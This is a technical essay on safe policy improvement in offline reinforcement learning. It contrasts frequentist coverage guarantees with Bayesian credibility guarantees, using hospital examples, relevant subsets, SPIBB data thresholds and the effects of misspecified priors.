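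Galesloot and colleagues define their goal with a fixed true environment, as a frequentist would, but describe the theorem for their shield against unsafe actions as "conditioned on a dataset". In the proof, they write that for any dataset their intervals contain the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. They build the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't imply this. If an outcome with a true probability of 0.5 occurs in all 20 samples, a 95% Hoeffding interval around the observed frequency runs from about 0.70 to 1, so given that dataset it is certain to exclude the true value.

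Another problem is that their intervals are centered on the mode of a Dirichlet posterior, not on the observed frequency. The two are equal if the prior is flat, but otherwise the prior pulls the center away from the data. Suppose an action has four possible next states, one with a true probability of 0.99, and the prior parameter for each state is 10. If all 36 logged examples lead to the likely state, its estimated probability is (36 + 9)/(36 + 36) = 0.625. Hoeffding's margin at an error level of 0.001 is 0.325, so the interval ends at 0.95. If fewer of the 36 examples led to that state, the upper end would be even lower, so the interval misses the true value in every possible log of 36 examples.

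Some results called "safe policy improvement" have no δ. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies a system that keeps interacting with its environment while it learns. Its first theorem shows that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, performance never falls if each update changes the probability of every action by only a limited factor. The theorem uses exact averages over the environment, which a fixed log can't supply, so there is no sampling error for a δ to limit.

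## What each guarantee says once the data are in

Suppose a method with a 95% coverage guarantee has just given a hospital a new policy. The manager asks whether the hospital can be 95% sure that this policy is no worse than the baseline. In 1937, Neyman considered the same question about a confidence interval and said the answer was obviously no, because his probabilities describe the procedure and not any one result.

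The method avoids failure in at least 95% of logs, but the hospital can't conclude that the probability for its own log is about 95% just because it has no reason to think that log is unusual. Morey and colleagues call this inference the fundamental confidence fallacy. Knowledge from outside the log can make the probability different from 95%, as the earlier example with the pessimistic prior showed. Knowledge from inside the log can do so too, because the manager may be able to see that this is the kind of log in which the method often errs.

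### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues adapted an example that the statistician B. L. Welch published in 1939. A 10-meter research submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along its length. Two bubbles rise independently from random points along the submarine. The rescuers have only one attempt and must use the bubbles to locate the hatch.

The hatch must be within 5 meters of both bubbles. If the bubbles surface 9 meters apart, they came from near opposite ends of the submarine, so the hatch is within half a meter of their midpoint. If they surface 0.5 meters apart, the hatch could be up to 4.75 meters from the midpoint in either direction.

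Four statisticians each propose a 50% confidence interval centered on the midpoint between the two bubbles. Each interval contains the hatch exactly half the time over all possible pairs of bubbles, but how often it contains the hatch can be very different for pairs with a given gap.

| 50% interval | Contains the hatch, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Contains the hatch, bubbles 9 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 m on each side of the midpoint | 31% | 100% |
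| From one bubble to the other | 5% | 100% |
| From one bubble to the other, without impossible positions | 5% | 100% |
| Middle half of the possible positions (Bayesian, flat prior) | 50% | 50% |

The interval from one bubble to the other contains the hatch 50% of the time on average. In a quarter of cases, the bubbles are at least 5 meters apart and the interval is certain to contain the hatch. In the other three-quarters, it contains the hatch only a third of the time. Rescuers who have seen the bubbles know which group they are in.

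An interval's width can also mislead. The third method gives an interval from 1 to 1.5 meters whether the bubbles surface at 1 and 1.5 or at −3.5 and 6. In the first case the hatch could be anywhere along a 9.5-meter stretch, while in the second it must be inside the interval. Yet by the usual frequentist standard this method is the best of the four, because it is the least likely to include any given wrong position.

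### Recognizable subsets

Fisher thought a probability applies to a particular case only if the case belongs to no recognizable subset with a different probability. Pairs of bubbles less than a meter apart are one such subset. Casella writes in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* that Fisher had good intuition for choosing these subsets but left no general method. Buehler gave a formal criterion in 1959, and Robinson generalized it in 1979.

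For a lower bound on a policy's performance, the criterion concerns a set A of possible logs. The set is relevant, in the direction that should worry a hospital, if there is a fixed ε > 0 such that

P_D[ bound ≤ true performance | D in A, M ] ≤ 1 − δ − ε for every M

The criterion would be useless without the words "for every M". If A contained only the observed log, the bound would hold in some environments and fail in others, and the manager wouldn't know which environment was real. A relevant subset lowers the success rate in every environment, so the manager can account for it without knowing which one is real.

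Credible bounds based on a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1, have no relevant subsets. By the averaging identity, the posterior probability of error and the actual error rate have the same average over the prior within any set of logs, so the actual rate can't exceed the posterior probability in every environment. But Casella adds that these bounds generally lack a coverage guarantee.

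A coverage guarantee doesn't rule out relevant subsets. The statistician Debabrata Basu made this point with a 95% interval computed from a random number that had nothing to do with the unknown quantity. A hospital could similarly ignore its log and adopt the new policy only if a 20-sided die lands on 1. In every environment, it would adopt a worse policy at most 5% of the time. But if the die lands on 1, the guarantee gives the hospital no reason to trust the policy.

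Standard methods can have milder versions of this problem. Brown showed in 1967 that the usual 95% interval for an average, based on Student's t distribution, contains the true value more than 95% of the time, by at least a fixed margin, when the observed average is small compared with its spread. It must therefore contain the true value less than 95% of the time when the observed average is large compared with its spread. This matters in policy improvement because a hospital switches policies when it observes a large improvement. But Robinson proved that there is no set of possible datasets for which the t interval's success rate falls below 95% by at least a fixed amount in every environment, so the problem is much less serious than in the submarine example.

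### A small log and a large one

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, described a case with normally distributed errors. A coin toss decides whether a researcher takes one measurement with a precise or an imprecise instrument, and the researcher knows which. An obvious 5% test rejects the hypothesis that the true value is zero if the measurement is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero, using the standard deviation of the instrument chosen. A more powerful 5% test sets the threshold at 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument and 5 for the precise one. This test rejects a true hypothesis about 10% of the time with the imprecise instrument and almost never with the precise one.

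The same thing can happen with policy logs. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a hospital's log holds 10 or 1,000 trials of a new action. Each trial measures the action's advantage over the baseline, with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. If the new action is very slightly worse than the baseline, the hospital's test leads it to wrongly adopt the action in 9.9% of small logs and 0.1% of large ones. The overall rate is 5%, so the method has a coverage guarantee with δ = 0.05. But the manager can count the trials, and for logs with 10 trials the test's error rate can be as high as 9.9%.

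A test designed this way can detect more improvements. Suppose the true advantage is 0.3. A test with a 5% error rate for each log size detects it in 24% of small logs and practically all large ones, or 62% overall. The uneven test detects it in 37% of small logs and practically all large ones, or 68% overall.

Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, imagines a consultant who exploits this trade-off by giving clients with imprecise instruments intervals that are too short and clients with precise ones intervals that are longer than necessary. With two instruments whose standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, the consultant's 95% intervals are about 15% shorter on average than a competitor's, but half the clients get intervals that contain the true value only 90% of the time. Fraser considers this a clear violation of good sense, although it follows from minimizing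 average length subject to an overall confidence level.

The lower bound from the hospital's uneven test is too high in 9.9% of small logs, whatever the true advantage is, so the small logs are a relevant subset by Buehler's criterion. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, describe the problem as a betting market. Suppose the hospital treats 5% as the probability that its bound is too high and, for 5 cents, sells a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A buyer who sees that the log is small can resell the ticket for 9.9 cents to people who have also noticed, and makes 4.9 cents whether or not the bound is right. Pawitan and colleagues think that a confidence level applies to an observed result only if nobody can make a riskless profit against it like this.

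### Conditioning on visit counts

A frequentist can fix this without using a prior. Cox recommends comparing the observed data only with data that match them in every ancillary feature, meaning one that carries no information about the unknown quantity because its distribution doesn't depend on it. A coin toss determined the size of the log, so the size is ancillary, and the hospital should use a test that errs on at most 5% of logs with 10 trials. This is still a coverage guarantee, but for a narrower class of logs. The detection rate falls from 68% to 62%.

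In the submarine example, the gap between the bubbles is ancillary because it doesn't depend on where the submarine is. For a given gap, the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance of the hatch, so a 50% interval conditioned on the gap extends half that distance on each side of the midpoint. This is the same as the Bayesian interval. Pawitan and colleagues prove a more general result for continuous data. If the analyst conditions on an ancillary feature that contains all the information missing from the estimate, then under some technical conditions the resulting confidence level has the correct coverage and no relevant subsets remain.

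Frequentists can also point out that the usual bounds for problems with finitely many states and actions already depend on visit counts, the number of times the log contains each action in each state. Hoeffding's margin for yes-or-no outcomes at the 5% level is 0.387 with 10 trials and 0.039 with 1,000, and the error limit holds at each number of trials. Petrik and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues similarly use a wider ambiguity set where the log has fewer examples. With a small log, the hospital then usually keeps its baseline, and the error limit doesn't rise to 9.9%.

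Importance sampling doesn't automatically have this advantage. Suppose the baseline gives each patient a new treatment with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives the old treatment, which is known to succeed half the time. The log covers 100 patients, and the candidate policy always gives the new treatment. Each patient who received the new treatment has a weight of 10, so the importance-sampling estimate is the number of successes with that treatment divided by 10. If the new treatment's success rate is just below one half, 2.8% of logs contain at least 10 such successes and 6.3% contain at least 9, so an exact 5% test requires at least 10 to adopt the candidate.

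This test's error rate depends on how many patients happened to receive the new treatment. It is 0.1% if 10 did and 15.1% if 15 did. The manager can read this number from the log, and it is ancillary because its distribution depends only on the baseline's known probabilities. A 5% test that takes the number into account would require 12 successes among 15 patients, not 10.

Frequentists also defend the overall error rate. A safety authority that approves a method for hundreds of hospitals may want to limit the total number of bad policies they adopt, and controlling the overall rate does that. The hospitals needn't have similar problems, as Neyman explained in a passage quoted in Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018). Cox accepts the uneven test if the aim is a rule with certain long-run properties, but he doubts that asking for those properties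 is very sensible.

His doubt seems justified in the hospital example. If all the new actions were very slightly worse than the baseline, 99% of the wrong adoptions would happen in hospitals with small logs. The authority could prevent this by requiring a 5% limit for each log size, which also guarantees a 5% limit overall. This requirement would miss some improvements, but patients at a hospital with a small log don't benefit from an especially strict test at another hospital.

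The hospital could also keep the uneven test and state a different confidence level for each log size, 90.1% for small logs and 99.9% for large ones. Casella discusses a similar proposal by the statistician James Berger, in which the stated level may vary with the data as long as it doesn't exceed the true coverage on average. With separate levels, the manager would know that the risk is higher for small logs, but the test would make just as many errors.

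### When the counts carry information

Conditioning on the number of trials works when a coin toss or a fixed budget determined that number, but fails when data collection stopped because of the outcomes. Suppose a hospital gives a new treatment to up to 20 patients, runs an exact 5% test after each one and stops as soon as the treatment passes. The baseline succeeds half the time, so five successes in a row are enough to pass. Every log with five patients therefore contains five successes and leads to adoption. If the treatment is worse than the baseline, the failure rate among these logs is 100%.

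The manager can't treat the five patients as a number fixed in advance either. The chance of five successes in five trials is 3.1% when the success rate is one half. But the hospital gave the treatment many chances to pass, and with a success rate just below one half it would wrongly adopt the treatment nearly 10% of the time. A valid frequentist calculation must include every log this stopping rule could have produced. The posterior needs no such adjustment, as in Little's clinical trial.

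In a Markov decision process, visit counts can carry information even if nobody stopped collecting data early. For example, the number of patients who reach intensive care depends on how often the treatments send them there, which affects the policy's performance, so conditioning on that number discards some of the evidence. A bound that allows for every possible count avoids this but must be somewhat wider.

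Deciding what to condition on can also require judgment. Pawitan and colleagues acknowledge that a problem may have several suitable ancillary features and that the confidence level may depend on which one the analyst chooses. If the analyst conditions on everything in the log, only that log remains, so the error rate is 0 or 1. Basu concluded from such difficulties that inference should be Bayesian.

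### The critics of the submarine example

Frequentists had objected to examples like the submarine before Morey and colleagues used it. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, criticizes a simpler example, in which a rule estimates an unknown number from two observations. Each observation is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the number. If the observations differ, the rule takes their average, which is exactly the unknown number. If they are the same, the rule subtracts one from their shared value and is right half the time. The rule is right 75% of the time overall, but anyone who has seen the observations knows whether the relevant figure is 100% or 50%.

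Spanos calls the example rigged because the range of possible observations depends on the unknown number, which lets people rule out values by logic alone. He adds that the rule has no claim to be optimal and would not become more precise with more data. These are good reasons not to expect such extreme results from ordinary data. He also denies that 75% is a legitimate coverage probability, arguing that it requires assigning probabilities to the unknown number. That objection fails because, for any fixed value of the number, the rule is right for three of the four equally likely pairs of observations. In Cox's example, the range of the measurements doesn't depend on the unknown value, yet the error rate still varies from almost zero to about 10%.

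Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines* correctly objects that all four submarine intervals have the same center, so the rescuers would drop the line in the same place whichever they used. It also considers a 50% interval a strange choice when lives are at stake. In safe policy improvement, however, the ends of the interval affect the decision, because a method often adopts a policy only if the lower bound on the policy's performance reaches the baseline's performance.

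Replication Index argues that people can reasonably apply a long-run rate to a single case if they have no other relevant information. Morey and colleagues could agree, because the rescuers in their example do have other relevant information, the gap between the bubbles.

Morey and colleagues also show the problem outside invented examples, in a published interval for the share of variation in an outcome due to differences between groups. With three groups of ten people and almost no difference between the group averages, the 68% interval can run from 0 to 0.01. This looks very precise, although 30 people provide little information about the share. If the averages are slightly closer together, the interval is empty. They found several studies that reported such intervals without mentioning that the width could be misleading.

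These examples prove that coverage alone doesn't justify applying the confidence level to an observed result, but not that the level is always misleading. For the mean of normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, the usual interval has no relevant subsets and is the same as the credible interval from a flat prior. In a 2017 commentary on Morey and colleagues, Perezgonzalez suggests that with uninformative priors the distinction may make no practical difference to people who use intervals only as ranges of values.

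Even when the numbers match, the flat prior may be unreasonable. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who agreed with Morey and colleagues, described a hypothetical study of a small effect. The study estimates an odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.2, where an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A flat prior gives the same interval, but real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2, so Gelman wouldn't accept the interval as a description of what to believe.

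### Two model sentences

After a coverage guarantee, the hospital can describe the method's error rate and the logs to which it applies. If the limit holds for each set of visit counts, a correct statement would be:

> "In any environment that meets our method's assumptions, the method adopts a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of logs with the same visit counts as ours."

If the limit holds only for logs of all sizes taken together, the hospital has to say so and should also report how many trials its own log contains. In either case, it cannot add that this policy has a 95% chance of being at least as good as the baseline.

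After a credibility guarantee, the hospital can make a statement about the policy itself, but must include the prior and the model:

> "Given our log, model and published prior, the probability that this policy is worse than the baseline is at most 5%."

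## Searching many policies, and how much data each guarantee needs

The policy in either sentence is usually chosen by searching through many candidates. The more policies a method compares, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck. A frequentist has to allow for this, but formally a Bayesian doesn't have to.

### The best of ten treatments

Suppose a hospital has tried ten new treatments on 20 patients each. The baseline succeeds half the time, so the exact 5% test requires 15 successes, as before. A treatment whose success rate is just below one half passes this test in 2.1% of logs. With two such treatments, the chance that at least one passes is 4.1%. With ten, the hospital would adopt a treatment worse than the baseline in 18.9% of logs, even though each test on its own stays within the 5% limit.

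The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. If each of the ten tests errs in at most 0.5% of logs, the chance of at least one error is at most 5%, even when the tests share data. Each treatment then needs 17 successes, which makes real improvements harder to find. A treatment that works 70% of the time reaches 15 successes in 42% of logs, but 17 in only 11%.

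Another remedy is to search for a policy in one part of the log and run a single test on the rest, as the 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues does. That test can use all of δ, but it has less data. If a treatment works 60% of the time and the log has 100 trials of it, a 5% test on all of them detects the improvement in about 62% of logs. If the search uses a fifth of the trials, this drops to about 55%. The hospital also gets only one attempt, because if the candidate fails and it tries its second choice on the same held-out data, it is running two tests again.

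The same rule covers choices that don't look like tests, such as the shape of an ambiguity set. Behzadian and colleagues use data to find the direction that matters most for the return, then make the set narrower in that direction. Their frequentist theorems require the set's shape to be independent of the data that determine its size, so the user should have a separate dataset for each. Their Bayesian algorithm computes both from one posterior.

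### Why the Bayesian makes no correction

Suppose one of the ten treatments has 15 successes. With an independent uniform prior for each treatment, the posterior probability that this treatment is worse than the baseline is 1.3%, whether the hospital tried it alone or alongside nine others. The search is a rule for choosing a policy from the log, so once the log is fixed, the policy is too. Its posterior probability of failure is therefore the same as if someone had named it in advance.

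This reasoning is valid but depends heavily on the prior. Suppose all ten success rates are just below one half. The Bayesian rule from the 20-trial example adopts a treatment after at least 14 successes, so it errs in 5.8% of logs with one treatment and in 45% with ten. The uniform prior makes it very unlikely that all ten rates would be so close together, so such cases hardly affect the rule's average failure rate under that prior.

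Search makes a wrong prior more harmful because it favors the policies whose value the prior overstates. Suppose the true advantages of 100 policies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure each from the log with a noise variance of 1. The highest measurement will be about 3.5 on average. A Bayesian with the correct prior halves it and expects an advantage of about 1.8, which is right on average. A Bayesian who thinks the advantages have a variance of 9 subtracts only a tenth and expects about 3.2, which is 1.4 too high. For a policy picked at random, the errors from this wrong prior average out to zero.

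A hierarchical prior would help, because it estimates the spread of the advantages from all 100 measurements. The variance of the measurements would be about 2, while the wrong prior implies 10.

### Bounds that hold for every policy

In a Markov decision process, a Bonferroni correction may have to cover a huge number of policies. With 25 states and four actions, there are 4²⁵ ways to choose one action per state, or about a quadrillion. But the data required by Hoeffding's inequality grow only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For δ = 0.05, covering all 4²⁵ policies takes 12.6 times as much data as covering one.

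Ambiguity sets avoid the need to count policies. If the set contains the true environment, each policy's worst performance within the set is a valid lower bound on its true performance. This holds for all policies at once, however many are searched. Petrik and Russell prove their frequentist theorem in this form. The guarantee requires a larger set, however. The sum of absolute differences between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to any group of states, so the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 2^S groups that can be formed from S states.

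Most of those groups matter only if the states could have any values. If the user knows in advance how the states rank from best to worst, S groups are enough, and Petrik and Russell derive a smaller set on this assumption. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, this set needs less than half as much data for the same radius. They use it mainly to study the limits of concentration inequalities, but include it in their experiments even where the ranking is uncertain.

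### Eight million visits

SPIBB, the baseline-bootstrapping method, departs from the baseline only for actions that the log contains at least N∧ times in a given state. In the 2018 version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues give this threshold as

N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( SA · 2^S / δ )

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and ζ is the loss the user will tolerate. Take 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 24.9, so the threshold is about 8 million visits to each state-action pair. A log that met it for all 100 pairs would have 800 million transitions.

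The final version of the paper keeps the constant 8 but adds a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which raises the threshold to 8.2 million visits. This is still too low for SPIBB, because the formula comes from a theorem about ordinary learning with enough data on every pair. Laroche and colleagues' safety theorem for SPIBB allows twice the loss for the same error in the estimates, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires four times the data, or 32.8 million visits, unless a large estimated improvement offsets some of the loss. Wienhöft and colleagues' tighter formula, as given by Engelen and colleagues, still requires about 13 million.

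Very little of this is due to δ. In the 2018 formula, the logarithm is 24.9, the sum of 17.3 for the groups of states, 4.6 for the 100 state-action pairs and 3.0 for δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 would require only 18% more data. Dropping the protection for groups and pairs would cut the requirement by a factor of about eight, to almost a million visits. The rest comes from the small tolerance and from assuming that errors in the transition probabilities build up in the worst possible way over a long horizon. The long horizon alone contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² = 400.

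### Thresholds set by hand

These numbers describe a real experiment, in which Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 cells and four moves. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and γ was 0.95. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6, so a tolerance of 0.1 is half of the available improvement. Their largest logs had 10,000 trajectories, so one action in one cell would have to occur about 820 times per trajectory to reach 8.2 million visits. SPIBB would therefore have kept the baseline every time with the theoretical threshold.

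They instead treated N∧ as a setting and tried values from 5 to 100. The safety theorem still holds for these values, but it allows very large losses. The table gives the allowed loss for δ = 0.05, before subtracting the estimated improvement.

| Threshold N∧ | Loss allowed by the theorem |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 20 | 128 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 |
| 32,800,000 | 0.10 |

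The baseline can't lose more than 0.4, because returns are never negative. The theorem therefore excludes nothing until the threshold is around 2 million.

When the user sets the threshold by hand, δ doesn't affect the policy. SPIBB with N∧ = 20 returns the same policy for δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, and only the allowed loss changes, from 128 to 137. If the user instead fixes the allowed loss at 0.1 and solves for δ, the formula gives an upper bound of 6.7 billion on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

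The evidence that SPIBB is safe at these thresholds comes from simulation. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs for each setting and averaged the performance of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, this average at least matched the baseline's performance except with low thresholds and logs of ten trajectories. When a random policy collected the data, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and logs of up to 20 trajectories. A variant with no safety theorem, which can also drop rarely tried actions, was even safer in most of the experiments. These results are useful, but they come from particular environments and don't establish a coverage guarantee for all environments.

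Laroche and colleagues also say that their theory predicts some of the losses they saw on randomly generated problems, because it guarantees only approximate improvement. This overstates what the theory predicts. With 50 states and a threshold of 10, it allows a loss of over 200 on problems where the return is at most 1, so any result would have been consistent with it.

Researchers still usually set the threshold by hand. Galesloot and colleagues call the number of examples needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large" and use thresholds of 3 and 7. With 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, Laroche and colleagues' formula gives an error margin of 5.4 for three examples, which exceeds the maximum possible distance of 2 between two probability distributions. Engelen and colleagues use thresholds of 200 and 1,000. In their rock-paper-scissors game, the higher threshold reduces the allowed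 loss from about 41 to 19.

### How tight the Bayesian bounds are

A credibility guarantee has no comparable figure, because the amount of data it needs depends on the prior. With the optimistic prior from the earlier table, the posterior probability of failure is below 0.1% before the first trial, so the guarantee needs no data. Petrik and Russell acknowledge that a suitable prior can make the advantage of their Bayesian sets arbitrarily large or small.

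Their experiments measure the advantage in a few cases. They chose a true environment, simulated datasets from it and used several methods to compute a lower estimate of performance from each dataset. They then recorded the average gap between the estimate and the best achievable return, and how often the estimate exceeded the chosen policy's true performance. The second figure is a frequentist error rate, even for the Bayesian methods.

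The simplest test had one action that could lead to five states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the prior that the Bayesian methods used, and simulated 200 datasets of each size. The Hoeffding sets gave the loosest estimates, even though Petrik and Russell had tightened them by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. Credible sets were tighter, and the sets adapted to the computed state values were tighter still. The posterior mean gave the closest estimates, but they were too high too often to give any protection.

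At 95% confidence, the estimates from Hoeffding sets and credible sets were never too high. Those from the adapted sets were too high about 5% of the time, which matches the error rate the user specified. With one action and fixed state values, an adapted set gives the 5th percentile of the posterior. The prior was correct, so the true value should fall below that percentile in 5% of cases. Error rates were almost identical in an inventory test with an informative prior, where the credible sets outperformed the Hoeffding sets by a wider margin.

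Petrik and Russell tested the sets on two full decision problems. The first was RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must work against a current, run with a uniform prior and 100 repetitions. Credible sets were only slightly tighter than Hoeffding sets, while the adapted sets were much tighter. In the second, a manager can treat a growing animal population to slow its growth. Credible sets benefited from an informative prior there. None of the robust methods gave an estimate that was too high in either problem, which Petrik and Russell take as a sign that even the adapted sets, their own method, are still too conservative.

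Dividing δ among the state-action pairs explains much of this caution. The population problem has 20 states and two actions, so with δ = 0.05 each pair gets 0.125%, which puts its bound about 3 standard deviations below the mean if the distribution is normal. The method then assumes that every pair is this far below its mean at once. If the errors in the 20 states a policy passes through were independent and equally important, the bound would be about 13.5 standard deviations below the mean of their total, when 1.645 would be enough. The division is necessary because the method builds its bound one pair at a time, not because it searches many policies, which a Bayesian doesn't need to correct for.

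### Credible sets and the number of states

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify another cause, the unneeded protection that credible sets give for all policies and all state values. They prove that with plenty of data, the credible set is wider in some direction than the percentile criterion requires, by a factor of at least

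√( χ²(S − 1, 1 − α) ) / z(1 − α)

where α is the error level for one state-action pair, the numerator contains a percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and z is the matching percentile of the normal distribution. At α = 0.05, the factor is 1.9 for five states, 3.7 for 25 and 6.7 for 100. The width of a set shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so with 25 states it would take more than 13 times as much data to make up the difference.

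They illustrate this with Behzadian and colleagues' example of two common outcomes and a rare bad one. At 80% confidence, their credible set guarantees a return of only 0.025. They give the percentile itself as 0.17, though an exact calculation from the same posterior gives 0.153.

Their algorithm computes the value of each action in each state under many posterior draws and takes a low percentile, without building sets. It then picks the action with the highest percentile and repeats until the values settle. To get a credibility guarantee, the user divides δ by the number of states instead of the number of state-action pairs, so the result is still cautious. Lobo and colleagues compared methods by the 5th percentile of return over a separate set of posterior draws. On an inventory problem, their method scored 458, against 370 for ordinary credible sets and 0 for Hoeffding sets. On RiverSwim,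 it was barely better than credible sets. This comparison assumes that the posterior is right, so it doesn't test how often the bounds fail in a fixed environment.

Behzadian and colleagues report how much their reshaped sets improve each kind of guarantee. They measure the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return in the average environment, as a fraction of that best return, so lower is better. The table gives their results for δ = 0.05 with sets based on absolute differences.

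| Problem | Bayesian, usual shape | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, usual shape | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With the usual shape, the frequentist guarantee is often only slightly worse than the Bayesian one. Reshaping helps the Bayesian guarantee much more than the frequentist one. On the cart problem, it removes most of the Bayesian loss but almost none of the frequentist loss. Behzadian and colleagues conclude that frequentist bounds on whole probability distributions are generally useful only with quite large samples.

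### Saving data with known structure

A frequentist can also reduce the data requirement without a prior, by using facts about how the environment works. Engelen and colleagues pool the examples of actions that have the same transition probabilities. In a grid where the chance of slipping is the same in every cell, each move provides evidence about all the cells. If all 100 state-action pairs in the 25-cell grid shared one distribution, a threshold of 8.2 million would apply to the pooled total rather than to each pair.

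They also remove some actions before looking at any data, which doesn't use up any of δ. If an action's best possible return is lower than the return another action guarantees, no optimal policy will use it. The user needs to know the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A more exact version of this test proved impractical. One solver took six hours to determine that a single state-action pair could not be removed, and another gave no answer in 12 hours.

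Pooling made SPIBB more than 100 times as data-efficient on the grid and in rock-paper-scissors, and removing actions improved data efficiency about as much on some other problems. These gains are relative to SPIBB with the same hand-set threshold, and they don't make up the difference between a threshold of 200 and one of several million.

Pooling can make the worst runs worse, because a wrong estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the five environments, some of the 1,024 runs produced policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the losses and kept the gain in efficiency. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within the allowed ζ, but in their taxi problem ζ was about 2,895. The guarantee also depends on the assumed structure being correct.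 If two actions that the user believes to be identical have different probabilities, more data will only increase confidence in a wrong estimate.

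## What happens when the prior is wrong

A wrong prior or model can mislead a Bayesian. The posterior depends on both, so a hospital can do the arithmetic correctly, get a 3% probability of failure, and still be about to harm its patients.

The damage from a wrong prior depends on how it is wrong. If it puts too much weight on environments where the new policy is good but still gives some weight to the true environment, the right data will correct it. If it gives the true environment no weight, no log can correct it. If the model's structure is also wrong, for example because it ignores a difference between two groups of patients, a larger log can concentrate the posterior more tightly on the wrong answer.

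### A favorable prior and 12 successes

In the 20-trial example, suppose the hospital's prior for the new action's success rate θ is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, which is what a uniform prior becomes after seven successes in eight trials. This prior has a mean of 80% and puts only a 2% probability on θ being below one half, the baseline's success rate.

After x successes in the 20 logged trials, the posterior probability that θ is below one half equals the chance of at least 8 + x heads in 29 flips of a fair coin. That chance is 6.8% for 11 successes and 3.1% for 12, so with δ = 0.05 the hospital adopts the new action after 12 or more successes.

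If θ is just below one half, 25.2% of logs contain at least 12 successes, so the error rate is about five times the stated 5%. The error rate here exceeds 5% for any θ between about 0.39 and 0.5, whereas with the uniform prior it did so only where the new action was worse by less than one percentage point. An action that succeeds 45% of the time is adopted in 13.1% of logs, and one that succeeds 40% of the time in 5.7%.

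The credibility guarantee still holds for anyone who accepts the prior, but someone with a uniform prior would put the probability of failure at 19.2% after the same 12 successes.

### A flat prior over 100 outcomes

The hospital might choose a flat prior to avoid favoring any possibility, but a prior that is flat over transition probabilities can put much more probability on some levels of performance than on others.

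Suppose an action can lead to 100 states. The patient recovers in 99 of them, which is worth 1, and dies in the other, which is worth 0. The baseline is worth 0.5. The log contains ten trials of the action, and all ten patients died.

The uniform Dirichlet prior gives each of the 100 states a parameter of 1. The ten deaths raise the bad state's parameter to 11 and the total to 110, so the posterior mean probability of death is 11/110, or 10%, and the treatment's expected value is 0.9. The treatment is worse than the baseline only if the probability of death exceeds one half, which has a posterior probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. The hospital would therefore adopt the treatment, even though all ten patients who received it died.

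This happens because the prior has the same effect as data from 100 imaginary patients, 99 of whom recovered. If every real patient died, the posterior probability of failure would first exceed 5% after the 77th death.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the outcomes. If the analyst merges the 99 good states into one called "recovery", a uniform prior over the two remaining outcomes gives a posterior mean probability of death of 11/12, or 92%. The posterior probability that the action is better than the baseline is 0.05%. Both analyses use a uniform prior and the same ten deaths, so "uninformative" describes neither prior well.

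### When data can correct a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two environments by the ratio of the logged data's probabilities under them. Suppose the true success rate is 45%, but the prior gives that rate a probability of one in a million and the rest to a rate of 55%. Each trial then shifts the odds towards the truth by about 2% on average, so the two rates become equally probable after about 690 trials.

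Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) call this minimum prior weight on the truth a "grain of truth" in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They accept that it is enough in the very long run, but point out that many decisions are made much sooner. Their example is a news website that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves.

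Data cannot correct a prior that assigns zero probability to the truth, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the product stays zero. A manager who is certain that the new action is at least as good as the old one assigns zero prior probability to success rates below one half. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the manager's posterior probability that the new action is worse is still exactly zero. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, does not cover such priors.

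The log must also contain the action in question. If two environments differ only in the effects of an action nobody has taken, each possible log is equally likely in both, so the odds between them never change. With the favorable prior from the first example, the posterior probability of failure for a treatment the hospital has never tried stays at 2%, which is low enough for adoption. A million records of other treatments would not change that probability if their effects are unrelated to this treatment's under the prior.

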